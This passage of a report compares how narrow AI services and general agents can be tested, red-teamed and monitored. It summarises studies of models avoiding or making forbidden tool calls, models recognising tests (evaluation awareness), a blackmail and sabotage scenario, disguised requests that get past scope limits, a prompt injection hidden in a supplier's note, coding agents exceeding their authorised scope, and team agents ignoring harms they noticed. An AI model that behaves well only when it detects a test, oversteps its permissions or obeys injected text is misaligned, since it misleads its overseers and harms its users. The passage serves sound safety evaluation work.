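The building firm's groups would have to span different kinds of office work, and Cartagena and Teixeira also provide some evidence on whether results from one kind apply to another. They used the same families of attack in every field. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 98 percent of human-resources cases but in only 49 percent of computer-systems cases. A tester who had tried only the human-resources cases would have expected a failure rate of 2 percent in the computer-systems cases, where the actual rate was 51 percent. Part of this gap may come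 from the benchmark, because each field had its own tools and its own rules about what was forbidden.

All six models did best in human resources and law, but four did worst in computer systems and the other two in education. Cartagena and Teixeira state that no model reverses the ranking of the fields, which contradicts their own figures. The fields that gave one model trouble are a useful hint about where to look in another, but the second model still needs to be tested.

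Changing the standing instructions made a large difference to how often the same model avoided forbidden calls. GPT-5.2 avoided them in 73 percent of cases when the instructions stressed safety and in 16 percent when they encouraged tool use. Claude's figures were 95 and 74 percent. Encouraging DeepSeek to use tools unexpectedly raised its rate from 21 to 50 percent, mainly because it made fewer calls of any kind.

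These results suggest that testing a base model once is not enough to establish that every service built on it is safe. Each vendor of a wrapped service writes its own instructions, and a safe result under one set of instructions may not hold under another. A general agent can use one set for all its jobs, so in this respect results should carry over better between its jobs than between wrapped services.

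Even the assistant's name, which vendors often choose themselves, can affect how it behaves. In a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research, Kutasov and colleagues found that the model misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suspect that the new name detached the model from the character it had learned in safety training.

### Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

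A result that carries over to every other test might still be a poor predictor of how a model behaves in real use. Drexler's concern about deception applies if the model can distinguish tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

Recent models appear to have more evaluation awareness than their predecessors. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports evaluation awareness in 43 percent of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audits, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. The percentages count transcripts that scored 6 or more, which means that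 the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made.

Assessors cannot rely on a model to say when it thinks it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for translating a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases in which the model internally treated a situation as a test without saying so. Lindsey expects that people who read only outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future, as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. He notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models.

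The 43 percent figure does not show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse. As cheema complains, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. If a model behaves well because it detects a test, real use is more dangerous than the results suggest. But Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude Sonnet 4 treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do. If so, the model may have behaved worse in the test than it would in a real office.

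If an agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the value of its passes depends on which tests it recognises. Suppose it recognises 43 percent of tests, chosen at random. Then 299 passes support a claim that its failure rate in real use is below 1.75 percent, rather than 1 percent, and the firm needs 525 passes to support the original claim. If the agent instead recognises exactly those tests in which it would otherwise misbehave, it will pass any number of them, and the passes will be no evidence of how it behaves in real use. This second case is a concern because scenarios that tempt a model to do serious harm also tend to look staged. In the blackmail test, for example, the model reads emails revealing that it will be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair.

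A purpose-built invoice reader should not have this problem, because it cannot represent that somebody is testing it. Its test scores can still be too high, for instance if the test invoices are cleaner than those that come in the post, but the bookkeeper can correct that by testing it on a random sample of invoices from the post.

The model inside a wrapped service may well be able to recognise tests, so it matters whether its input contains any clues. If the software sends it only a scanned invoice with the same instructions every time, the bookkeeper can test it on last month's real invoices, and the model cannot tell the test from ordinary work. A wrapped contract tool that accepts typed questions is more likely to reveal a test, because a tester may not write like a hurried manager.

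The general agent is the hardest to test without it detecting the test. A convincing test needs a mailbox with years of routine correspondence, a calendar with conflicts, and a bank portal that responds like the real one. Replaying real requests, as OpenAI does, removes the artificial wording, but the simulated tools can still reveal the test. Building a realistic environment would add to the cost of testing an agent, and a count of tests doesn't include that cost.

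### The claims that carry over best

A demonstrated ability, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's success on AISI's hardest network, is the safest test result to generalise. Evaluation awareness cannot undermine such a result, because a model cannot show an ability it lacks. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because the model may have held back or lacked the right tools.

If an agent obeys instructions hidden in invoices, it is reasonable to presume it has the same weakness on other jobs until tests show otherwise. Much more evidence is needed to conclude that an agent will resist hidden instructions in contracts because it resisted them in invoices. Claims that a model will not do something have held up poorly when the model moved from chat to using tools, or when its instructions changed.

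Limits enforced by other software do not depend on the model's dispositions. Cartagena and Teixeira found that models attempted forbidden calls about equally often whether or not software blocked those calls. When the models had neutral instructions, the software still reduced leaks of personal data into their replies, by 6 to 31 percentage points across all six models.

The firm can check its ten groups without running all 29,900 tests. It could run 299 tests on one type in each group and 30 on each of the other 90 types, for a total of 5,690. Thirty passes in a row rule out a failure rate above about 9.5 percent, so 30 tests are enough to detect a gap as wide as Claude's between personnel and computer systems. They are too few to show that the rate is below 1 percent, so for that the firm would still be relying on results from one type carrying over to the rest of its group.

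A developer with more data could measure carry-over directly by using results on some types of task to predict failure rates on types it had set aside, then testing those types and publishing the prediction errors. It would also need to compare the failure rate after a pass with the rate after a failure, as in the table above, because a low failure rate after a pass means little if the rate after a failure is just as low. The developer would have to repeat this for each new base model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 both had blackmail rates at or near zero, but that result was not equally trustworthy for both, so a tester who judged one model by experience with the other would have been wrong.

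## Red-teaming and monitoring a bounded service and an open-ended agent

The building firm's invoice reader doesn't need to send email to do its job, so any email it sends means something has gone wrong, regardless of recipient or content. The general agent can have good reason to send email, so a red-teamer has to find out who asked for the email, what they wanted, and whether the recipient should have had any attachment. A monitor watching the agent in use has to answer the same questions, usually within seconds.

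### What counts as a failure

Testers of a narrow service can treat any step outside its job as a failure. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant on a clinical research platform that answers questions about configuring the software. If a user asks it which treatment to choose, answering could breach regulations or professional norms even if the advice is medically correct, so the tester does not need a doctor to mark the answer.

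This rule covers only part of the red team's work. Reading a forged invoice is within the invoice reader's job, so the tester still has to compare the output with the right account number. The boundary also doesn't help testers judge a contract summary. A service that refuses proper requests has failed too, so testers have to try requests both inside and outside its job.

Few of a general agent's actions are failures in themselves. *CONTRA* (2026), which concerns red-teaming agents that users have customised, tells judges not to call a run safe just because nothing bad happened, the agent was polite, or it completed the task perfectly. Judges also should not call a run unsafe merely because the agent went ahead without asking, since asking is warranted only when the scope, reversibility or risk of an action clearly exceeds what the task implied. A judge therefore has to work out what the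 task implied, and two reasonable judges may disagree about that.

Checking only the final result would take much less work, but it would miss many problems in how the agent got there. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Levy and colleagues of web agents that managed code repositories and online shops under a written policy. The agents violated the policy in nearly 40 percent of the tasks they completed successfully.

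*BLINDSPOT* (2026) reduces the judging needed by starting with facts that a program can check. If the record shows the agent shared a restricted file, a cautious written reply does not count in its favour. AI judges handle only the questions that these checks leave open, and people handle disputed or doubtful cases. The labour this saves depends on how many of the agent's rules a program can check. Red-teaming by frontier developers before release can reveal the base model's capabilities, but it cannot establish whether the firm's accountant should have received a particular file.

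### Whether instructions keep a service to its job

A boundary is useful to testers only if the service stays inside it. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested wrapped services limited only by written instructions. They turned each of 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, into 21 single-purpose assistants, including one for a bank and one for scheduling medical appointments. The instructions listed what each assistant should and should not answer, gave examples of refusals, and included rules for resisting manipulation.

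Each model was tested on more than 220,000 items in English, Chinese and Hindi. Some items were questions within the assistant's scope, others were factual exam questions on unrelated subjects, and the rest were disguised versions of those exam questions.

The paper's detailed results show that three large models missed 12 percent of the plain out-of-scope requests and 83 percent of the disguised ones. Its introduction mistakenly gives the second figure as 71 percent, which is the increase in percentage points. Across the 12 models in the paper's comparison of all six model families, the average miss rates in English were 30 percent for plain requests and 74 percent for disguised ones.

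Closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, ranged from excellent to very poor on the English tests.

| Closed model | Proper requests accepted | Plain out-of-scope requests missed | Disguised requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 2% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97% | 1% | 63% |
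| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 2% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 92% | 22% |

The three smaller models each had a different serious weakness. A vendor with a simple product has a strong incentive to run it on a small, cheap model, so a buyer needs to know which model the service uses and to test again if the vendor switches to a cheaper one.

Better prompting helped, sometimes a lot. Lei and colleagues added a line after each request telling the model to return to its original instructions. With this line, Llama-3.3 (70B) refused 85 percent of disguised requests in English, up from 4 percent, and still accepted 98 percent of proper ones. But the same line cut Gemma-3 (27B)'s acceptance of proper requests from 74 to 37 percent, so a vendor who adopts the fix has to test it on the model the service uses.

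Answering one out-of-scope request could also make a model more likely to answer others. As an assistant for personnel questions, Llama-3.3 refused nearly all plain out-of-scope requests in a fresh conversation, but only 53 percent right after answering a disguised one. A service that reads invoices can avoid this problem by starting afresh with each invoice, but a conversational assistant that started afresh would lose the user's earlier messages.

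Most of these lapses, such as a bank's assistant answering a question about chemistry, would do little harm in themselves. Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers forbidden but harmless questions has lost control and may break more important rules too. That is plausible, but their tests do not show it, and the evidence on carry-over is a reason for caution. Their method shows that part of the red team's work takes little effort to repeat. They used the same 3,351 plain questions, in each language, for every assistant, and had a model produce the disguised versions. A firm with 100 wrapped services could reuse one collection of out-of-scope questions in the same way, though it would still need separate tests of each service's own job.

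All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the assistants could only answer questions. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests newer agents that can act, measuring whether they keep to a stated boundary when breaking it would help them reach a goal. It uses 30 web tasks, each run with and without the boundary. Automatic checks found violations in 4 to 32 percent of runs with a boundary, depending on the model. A judge with access to the full context found 331 more, which raised the range to 13 to 66 percent. How capable a model was and how well it kept to the boundary were separate matters, so a vendor cannot assume that a more capable model will be more obedient.

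### Limits enforced by code

A vendor can also put limits in the software around the model. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls these limits symbolic guardrails, meaning fixed rules that ordinary code enforces. For example, before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, the code checks that the ticket belongs to the customer asking.

To see how much such rules can cover, they examined the policies for three domain-specific agents: an airline's customer-service agent, a voice assistant in a car, and an assistant for medical records. Each has a fixed range of tasks and only the tools it needs for them. The policies contained 126 requirements on the agents, and code could enforce 93 of them, or 74 percent. Simple checks were enough for 95 percent of those.

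The share ranged from 34 of 57 requirements for medical records to 17 of 18 for the car. Code could not enforce rules about tone, a ban on making up information, some rules about following a procedure, or any rule that relied on common sense. For instance, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, and a program cannot reliably decide what counts as asking. Developers can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one that code can check, but the cruder rule also blocks some proper actions.

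Hong and colleagues then compared agents that had the rules only in their instructions with agents whose tools also enforced them. Without enforcement, agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20 to 78 percent of runs. The lowest rate was for GPT-5 as the airline's agent, and the highest was for the medical assistant when simulated users tried to manipulate it. With enforcement, the rate was necessarily zero because the code rejected every tool call that would have broken one of these rules.

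Under strict rules, GPT-5's success rate rose from 59 to 72 percent on the car tasks and from 59 to 67 percent on the medical records tasks. It barely changed on the airline tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that when an error message explains why an action was blocked, the agent can try a permitted route instead of finishing with the wrong result.

These results are encouraging for narrow services, with some reservations. Three agents are a small sample, and AI models wrote the medical rules. The 74 percent is also a share of the written rules and doesn't measure how much of the possible harm those rules cover. If the remaining quarter includes the rule against inventing a drug dose, that quarter may account for most of the danger.

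Hong and colleagues also reviewed 80 sets of safety and security tests for agents. None of the 55 for general-purpose agents stated rules that applied to all the agent's tasks and were precise enough to verify. Only 5 of the 25 for domain-specific agents did, which suggests that researchers often neglect to write such rules even where they could.

A general agent can still benefit from rules in code, such as a block on payments that no manager has approved, but rules that suit all its jobs are harder to find. A ban on sending email outside the firm would not hinder the invoice reader, but it would prevent the agent from writing to suppliers. An agent that can run commands and browse the web may also have several ways of doing what a rule is meant to prevent.

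Permissions also do little to limit what an agent uses its access for. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, several participants described agents that stayed within the workspace they were given but did more there than they were asked to do. If the firm lets its agent edit the calendar to book a site visit, the agent can use the same permission to cancel everyone's holidays.

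### Models that lack the other skills

The firmest limit on a service would come from building it on a model that can do only the service's task. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied two ways to make such a model, by training it only on that task or by extracting it from a general model.

In one experiment on an artificial task, small neural networks see a string of ones and zeros and have to say whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even. Four easy versions each involve four positions, and a hard version involves all 16. Of 40 networks trained on the hard version alone, none learned it within two billion examples. When the training also included the easy versions, 27 of 40 learned it. Some narrow skills may therefore depend on simpler ones that only broader training supplies.

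Michaud and colleagues describe the task as fairly contrived, and point out that a self-driving car can learn to drive without reading a large body of text. Invoice reading is probably similar, since developers have built tools for this from labelled invoices for years. Spotting an unusual clause in a contract may require much more general knowledge of language and business.

The other route was to remove parts of a general language model, Llama-3.2-1B, and retrain the rest on Python programs. For the same amount of data, this appeared to produce a better small Python model than training one from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. A vendor with access to a general model therefore has a practical way to make a smaller, specialised one.

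It is less clear that the smaller model is narrow. After retraining, models that had lost parts at random performed about as well as models that had lost the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that the model does not store its Python skills in a separate place. In the artificial task, after a network was cut down to one skill, a little training could often partly restore another. Adding a training penalty that favoured sparser networks removed the unwanted skill in that task, but Michaud and colleagues did not test what the language models could still do outside Python.

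A buyer should therefore treat a cut-down model as a general one until somebody has tested it outside its job. This is in line with Relins and Birks's view that assurance should depend on the model, not on how it is packaged. The buyer can rely on the limits of a purpose-built invoice reader because it outputs only four fields.

### A million actions a day

Limits also determine how much work a monitor creates. Suppose, using invented figures, that a large operator's AI systems take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 95 of those, and a person spends five minutes on each alert.

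If the monitor also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the 999,900 harmless actions, it produces 9,999 false alarms and about 10,100 alerts in total. Reviewing them takes about 840 hours a day, or 105 people working eight-hour shifts, and fewer than one alert in 100 is real. A tight rule check that raises false alarms on only 0.01 percent of harmless actions produces 100 false alarms and about 195 alerts. Reviewing those takes about 16 hours a day, or two people working eight-hour shifts, and nearly half the alerts are real.

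Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports measurements from a real monitor, which can replace the invented error rates. The monitor is an AI classifier that decides whether the company's coding agent may carry out each action that simpler rules have not already allowed. It blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from ordinary use by Anthropic's staff. It let through 17 percent of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

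| Monitor | Harmful actions caught, of 100 | False alarms a day | Hours of review a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, 1% false alarms | 95 | 9,999 | 841 | 0.9% |
| Anthropic's measured error rates | 83 | 4,000 | 340 | 2% |
| Invented rule check, 0.01% false alarms | 95 | 100 | 16 | 49% |

The estimate for narrow services may be too favorable, because it assumes that nearly every harmful action breaks a rule that code can test. If only 74 of the 100 did, review would take under 15 hours, but the check would miss 26 harmful actions instead of 5. The operator would then need a second, looser monitor for everything the rules do not cover, which would bring back some of the false alarms. An operator could also use tight rules for a general agent's actions that have clear limits, such as payments. The difference between 840 hours and 16 applies only to work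 for which nobody can write a rule.

The hours are also calculated as if every alert goes to a person. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually finds another way. People become involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm then only makes the agent try again, so even a monitor that raises false alarms fairly often may be practical. But the operator learns less about the monitor's mistakes if nobody reviews them, and this approach does nothing about the harmful actions that the classifier lets through.

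In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified deleting or overwriting something as dangerous, but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) had not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A monitor for an invoice reader never has to interpret an instruction like that.

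### Telling the monitor where the boundary is

Much of this difficulty may come from what users leave unsaid. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied three widely used coding agents, each with an automatic checker that approves or blocks its actions. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files it may delete. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approves.

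On 128 maintenance tasks of this sort, Claude Code's checker approved 54 percent of the out-of-scope actions its agent proposed, Qwen Code's approved 80 percent, and Codex's approved 93 percent. Stronger checking models did not reliably help. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so a checker could only have guessed them.

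Yang and colleagues then added one statement to each request, for example naming the owner and the project whose files the agent could delete. They tested nine models as checkers on the same recorded actions. With the statement, misses fell from 58 to 9 percent and false blocks from 25 to 9 percent. When the checkers could also see what the agent's tools had returned, misses fell to 2 percent. The agents also behaved better. Of 384 runs with the original requests, 91 ended with out-of-scope changes, while no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 new runs with the statements.

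This considerably weakens the case for narrow services. A written boundary made the models much easier to monitor without making them less general. The building firm might get much of the benefit of a narrow service by telling its agent which records it may change in each task.

But somebody has to write that boundary. A vendor writes the invoice reader's limits once, whereas the agent's limits change with every task. Yang and colleagues took their statements from the answer key, so they tested only complete and correct ones. A hurried manager who doesn't say whose files the agent may delete will probably leave out the statement too. Standing rules, such as never deleting anything that belongs to another person, would help with recurring tasks but not with unexpected ones.

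Stating a rule is also less effective than enforcing it. Even with the statements in place, the products' own checkers approved 8 to 26 percent of the recorded out-of-scope actions. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 such actions low for authorisation and medium for risk but still approved 16 of them, mostly because it judged the effect small or reversible. Program code that checked everything an action affected against the full statement would have blocked them all, if it could look up details such as the owner and the project.

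### People who approve an agent's actions

Many organisations rely on a person to approve an agent's actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this practice, done before the company made its automatic classifier the default. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with the agent, and replaced one approval request in each session with a request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

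Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer with a live system. The classifier's 89 percent figure also applies to commands that are obviously dangerous. Yang and colleagues got much worse results from Anthropic's checker when an action was wrong only because it broke an unstated limit.

Survey evidence also suggests that people approve agents' actions too readily. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 percent said that they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Developers who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write were only slightly less likely to say this, at 61 percent. Only 20 percent of all respondents log or audit what their agents do, so most could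 not easily investigate a mistake afterwards.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing problems with people's files. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the action would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A system that learns what to allow from past approvals could therefore learn to allow actions that users approved only because they were tired or under pressure.

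Better information helps reviewers. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, and a reviewer cannot tell from the request that the file contains what the user wanted to keep private.

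Eighty people made 960 decisions about requests like this, using one of four displays. They approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests with an ordinary approval prompt, 33 percent with a full log of earlier steps, and 24 percent with a single statement of the combined consequence, linked to the evidence. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. People also took longer with the better displays, with a median of 33 seconds for the consequence statement and 39 for the log, compared with 16 for the ordinary prompt.

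Half the requests in that study were unsafe, which is far more than in a normal office but close to the share of the tight rule check's alerts that are real. The looser monitor's alerts, of which fewer than 1 in 100 are real, are more like the long sessions in Anthropic's test. If reviewers stopped 76 percent of the real problems among the rule check's alerts, they would prevent 72 harmful actions a day. If they stopped 5 percent of the real problems among the looser monitor's alerts, they would prevent about 5 a day, after more than 50 times as much work. The two studies differ too much for these to be forecasts, but the harm reviewers miss because of false alarms could well matter more than the wages spent checking them.

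An agent's operator can reduce the number of approval requests by asking the user to approve a whole plan once instead of each step, an approach described in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39 percent of its proposed plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because they want a different design, not because they see a danger, but they evidently read them. However, a plan is only as informative as the agent makes it, and the agent in the invoice example departed from the user's wishes midway.

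### The cost of running 100 monitors

Under the tight check, splitting the operator's million daily actions among 100 services leaves the total unchanged at about 195 alerts a day. Each service takes 10,000 actions and raises about one false alarm a day. The extra work is writing 100 sets of rules and keeping them up to date.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that writing and testing the rules for one service takes 80 hours, so the 100 services need 8,000 hours. The large operator saves about 825 hours of review a day compared with the looser monitor, so it recovers that time in about ten days. If each set of rules also needs a day's upkeep every month, the upkeep occupies about five people full-time, whereas the looser monitor would have needed more than 100 additional reviewers.

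The building firm would reach a different answer. It handles 40,000 requests a year with five actions each, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate across 200,000 actions produces about 2,000 alerts, which take 167 hours to review. At that rate, the firm would need 48 years to recover the 8,000 hours, even if the monitors needed no upkeep. For a small organisation, 100 separate monitors make sense only if the vendors write the rules and spread the cost over many customers.

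Writing some rules also requires knowledge that a software engineer lacks. Hong and colleagues left ten of the enforceable medical rules out of their experiment because they had no medical expert to supply details such as the proper dosage units for each drug. The bookkeeper can supply the rules for invoices in an afternoon, but 100 services in many fields would need many such experts. A general agent doing the same 100 jobs needs the same knowledge, but its operator can deploy it without consulting those experts and may not notice what is missing.

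An operator can use one monitor for many kinds of task and still give it specific rules for each. Anthropic's classifier has fixed instructions for working out what an action does and whether the user agreed to it, and customers specify what to trust, what to block and what to allow as an exception. A firm could run one such monitor over 100 services with a short list of rules for each, or over one agent with a list for each type of task. Writing the rules would take much the same work either way. With services, the monitor can select the right list based on which service is acting, whereas with an agent it first has to identify which task the agent is doing.

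## What has to be tested when many services work together

A firm that has tested each of its services still has to find out what they do together. The invoice reader passes its four fields to a payment service, and each payment changes a bank balance that other services depend on. Some critics of the services model therefore take a third view, that when a general agent is divided into services, testers have to put much of the effort they save on the parts into testing the combination.

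### Strong services and weak ones

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) argued that Drexler's proposal faces a dilemma, because a powerful service is hard to make safe on its own and weak services are hard to combine into anything that could compete with a unified agent.

The second half of the dilemma depends on how well tasks divide. Ngo observed that many complex tasks do not split into separable parts. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. He accepted that a capable system might contain modules, but he expected a system that learned its own modules to outperform one whose modules people had to specify or even understand. In the building firm, reading an invoice is easy to separate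 from other work, but deciding whether to drop a supplier is harder to separate because it draws on invoices, contracts, late deliveries and what the site manager thinks of the foreman.

Something also has to assign work to the services, and Ngo imagined an overseer service that would do this. It would need a broad understanding of the world and have to run long enough to carry out complex plans, so it would lack the narrow scope that makes an invoice reader easy to test. A firm that bought one would have to assess it much as it would assess a general agent, and test the other services as well. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services. The disagreement would then be about whether such an overseer could compete with a unified one.

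Wei Dai, another early critic of the proposal, doubted that people could know when to trust some of the services meant to keep the others safe, such as one that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There is little history to train such a service on, and a narrow system could easily miss unprecedented consequences. A general reasoner might do better, but it could also replace many of the narrow services. Dai did not know how anyone could tell whether to believe the forecasting service unless it was a thin wrapper around a general system that already deserved trust.

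Dai's doubt is strongest when nobody can check an answer for years, and very weak when a bookkeeper can check it in a minute. Vendors have since built many services as wrappers around general models, as Dai's alternative required, but they did not first establish that those models are trustworthy in general.

Drexler conceded that even stable, optimised components could combine to behave in unexpected and harmful ways, possibly like an agent nobody intended. He also acknowledged that advanced services would make it easier to build the self-modifying agents he was arguing against. He called for research on how to design stable, transparent collections of services, and for research on agents so that designers would know which collections might start to act like one. He did not offer a test that a buyer could use to check whether a collection had begun to do so.

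### Reasoning from the parts to the whole

Engineers can draw conclusions about a system from tests of its parts by giving each part a contract. The contract states an assumption about what the part will receive and a guarantee about what it will do if the assumption holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a refund agent whose contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation and guarantees that refunds will stay within the authorised limit.

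Suppose the invoice reader has assumption *A*₁ and guarantee *G*₁, and the payment service that uses its output has *A*₂ and *G*₂. If *G*₁ implies *A*₂, then *G*₂ holds whenever *A*₁ does. Testers can check each service against its own contract and check the implication once, instead of testing the pair on every kind of invoice. When this works, it is a strong argument against the third view, because the extra work grows only with the number of links between services.

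The method can also reveal a fault before anyone runs a test. The reader guarantees that its four fields match the page. The payment service guarantees that it will pay each record it receives exactly once, to the account given. Suppose a supplier emails an invoice and then posts a paper copy. The reader returns two correct records and the firm pays twice, even though both services have met their specifications. The payment service's guarantee protects the firm only if each record is a separate debt, and writing down that assumption would have shown that the reader's guarantee, *G*₁, does not imply it.

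Even this check would miss some harms. Suppose the payment service pays approved invoices immediately if the account can cover them. Another service leaves $80,000 in the account every evening and moves the rest into savings. On Friday morning the payment service correctly pays a $50,000 invoice, and at noon the bank refuses to pay $60,000 in wages. Every assumption held and both services met their contracts, but neither contract includes the requirement that wages be paid, because it applies to the account as a whole.

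The safety engineer Nancy Leveson built a general theory on accidents of this kind. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a property of a whole system that arises from how its components interact, so no component can be safe or unsafe by itself. Her hazard analysis method, STPA, starts from the losses people want to prevent and works back to the actions that could cause them. An analyst at the firm would begin with "staff go unpaid" and ask what could empty the account before noon on a Friday. That question would lead the analyst to both services, whereas testing either one against its specification would not.

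A proof relates a system to a model of it, so even after a contract is proved, somebody still has to show that the model fits the world. For example, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out that a payment recorded within budget does not establish that the seller charged no additional fees. Buyers do not have to start from nothing, however, because makers of software modules can supply guarantees that combine when a developer builds tools from those modules.

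Contracts suit some services much better than others. A guarantee such as "the account number matches the page" is precise enough for the next service's contract to rely on, even if it holds only 99 percent of the time. "The summary is fair" is too vague, because nobody can tell whether it implies what the next service needs. The firm can therefore check its invoice reader and payment software separately and draw conclusions about how they work together, but it can hardly do this for a chain of services that exchange prose.

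### What current research on validation leaves out

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, looked for methods that could fill this gap. They screened 4,767 records from 2019 to March 2026 and classified 262 papers on validating AI systems that act over many steps. In 47 of the papers, the main concern was how several agents, services or people behave together. Of these, 36 used benchmarks and 10 monitored running systems. None of the 47 presented an assurance case, a category that includes safety cases.

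Even when a benchmark shows that one team of agents completed its tasks, separate tests of two agents do not establish that the two will be safe together. Mirto and colleagues found that contracts, component tests and fault injection all remain useful, but that none of them alone is enough to infer claims about the whole system from claims about its components. They attribute this partly to natural-language interfaces, which act as unspecified contracts and can change without notice.

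Only 14 of the 262 papers dealt mainly with whether evidence stays valid as a system changes. This gap is serious for a firm whose services come from several vendors. If a vendor updates the invoice reader and it starts returning dates in a different order, the payment service may fail even though nobody has changed it.

These figures count papers, not their quality, and a single reviewer did the screening. Mirto and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers in other fields have dealt with some of these problems for decades. Still, the counts suggest that a buyer who wants an established method for certifying a set of AI services will not find one.

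### Eight coders and a manager

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a team. In one task, agents built a program that decides whether to treat hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested each program on another 100, 28 of them sepsis cases.

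The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of the sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Catching 95 percent of the 28 cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Even if the agents discharged the other 73, the average cost would be $1,445. They could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between safety and cost.

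In some runs, a single agent did all the work. In the others, a manager divided the job into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another. The manager and coders all ran on the same model. The researchers repeated most arrangements about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A tester could not have predicted the size of the gap from a model's general ability or from its result on the other task.

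Srinivasan and colleagues propose diffusion of responsibility as the explanation. Coders in a team were less likely to run the complete program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it would miss sick patients. Those who did discover this more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to somebody else. Averaged over the models, the gap in the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4 once the analysis allowed for whether anyone had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. These three behaviours account for 84 percent of that gap, but much less of the gap in the recommender task, where the link was consistent only for Opus 4.7.

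This finding complicates the argument that narrow services are better because they keep to their jobs. A coder who leaves other modules alone is following instructions, and agents that change things outside their assignment cause other problems. But when every agent keeps to its assignment, a fault that falls outside all the assignments can go uncorrected.

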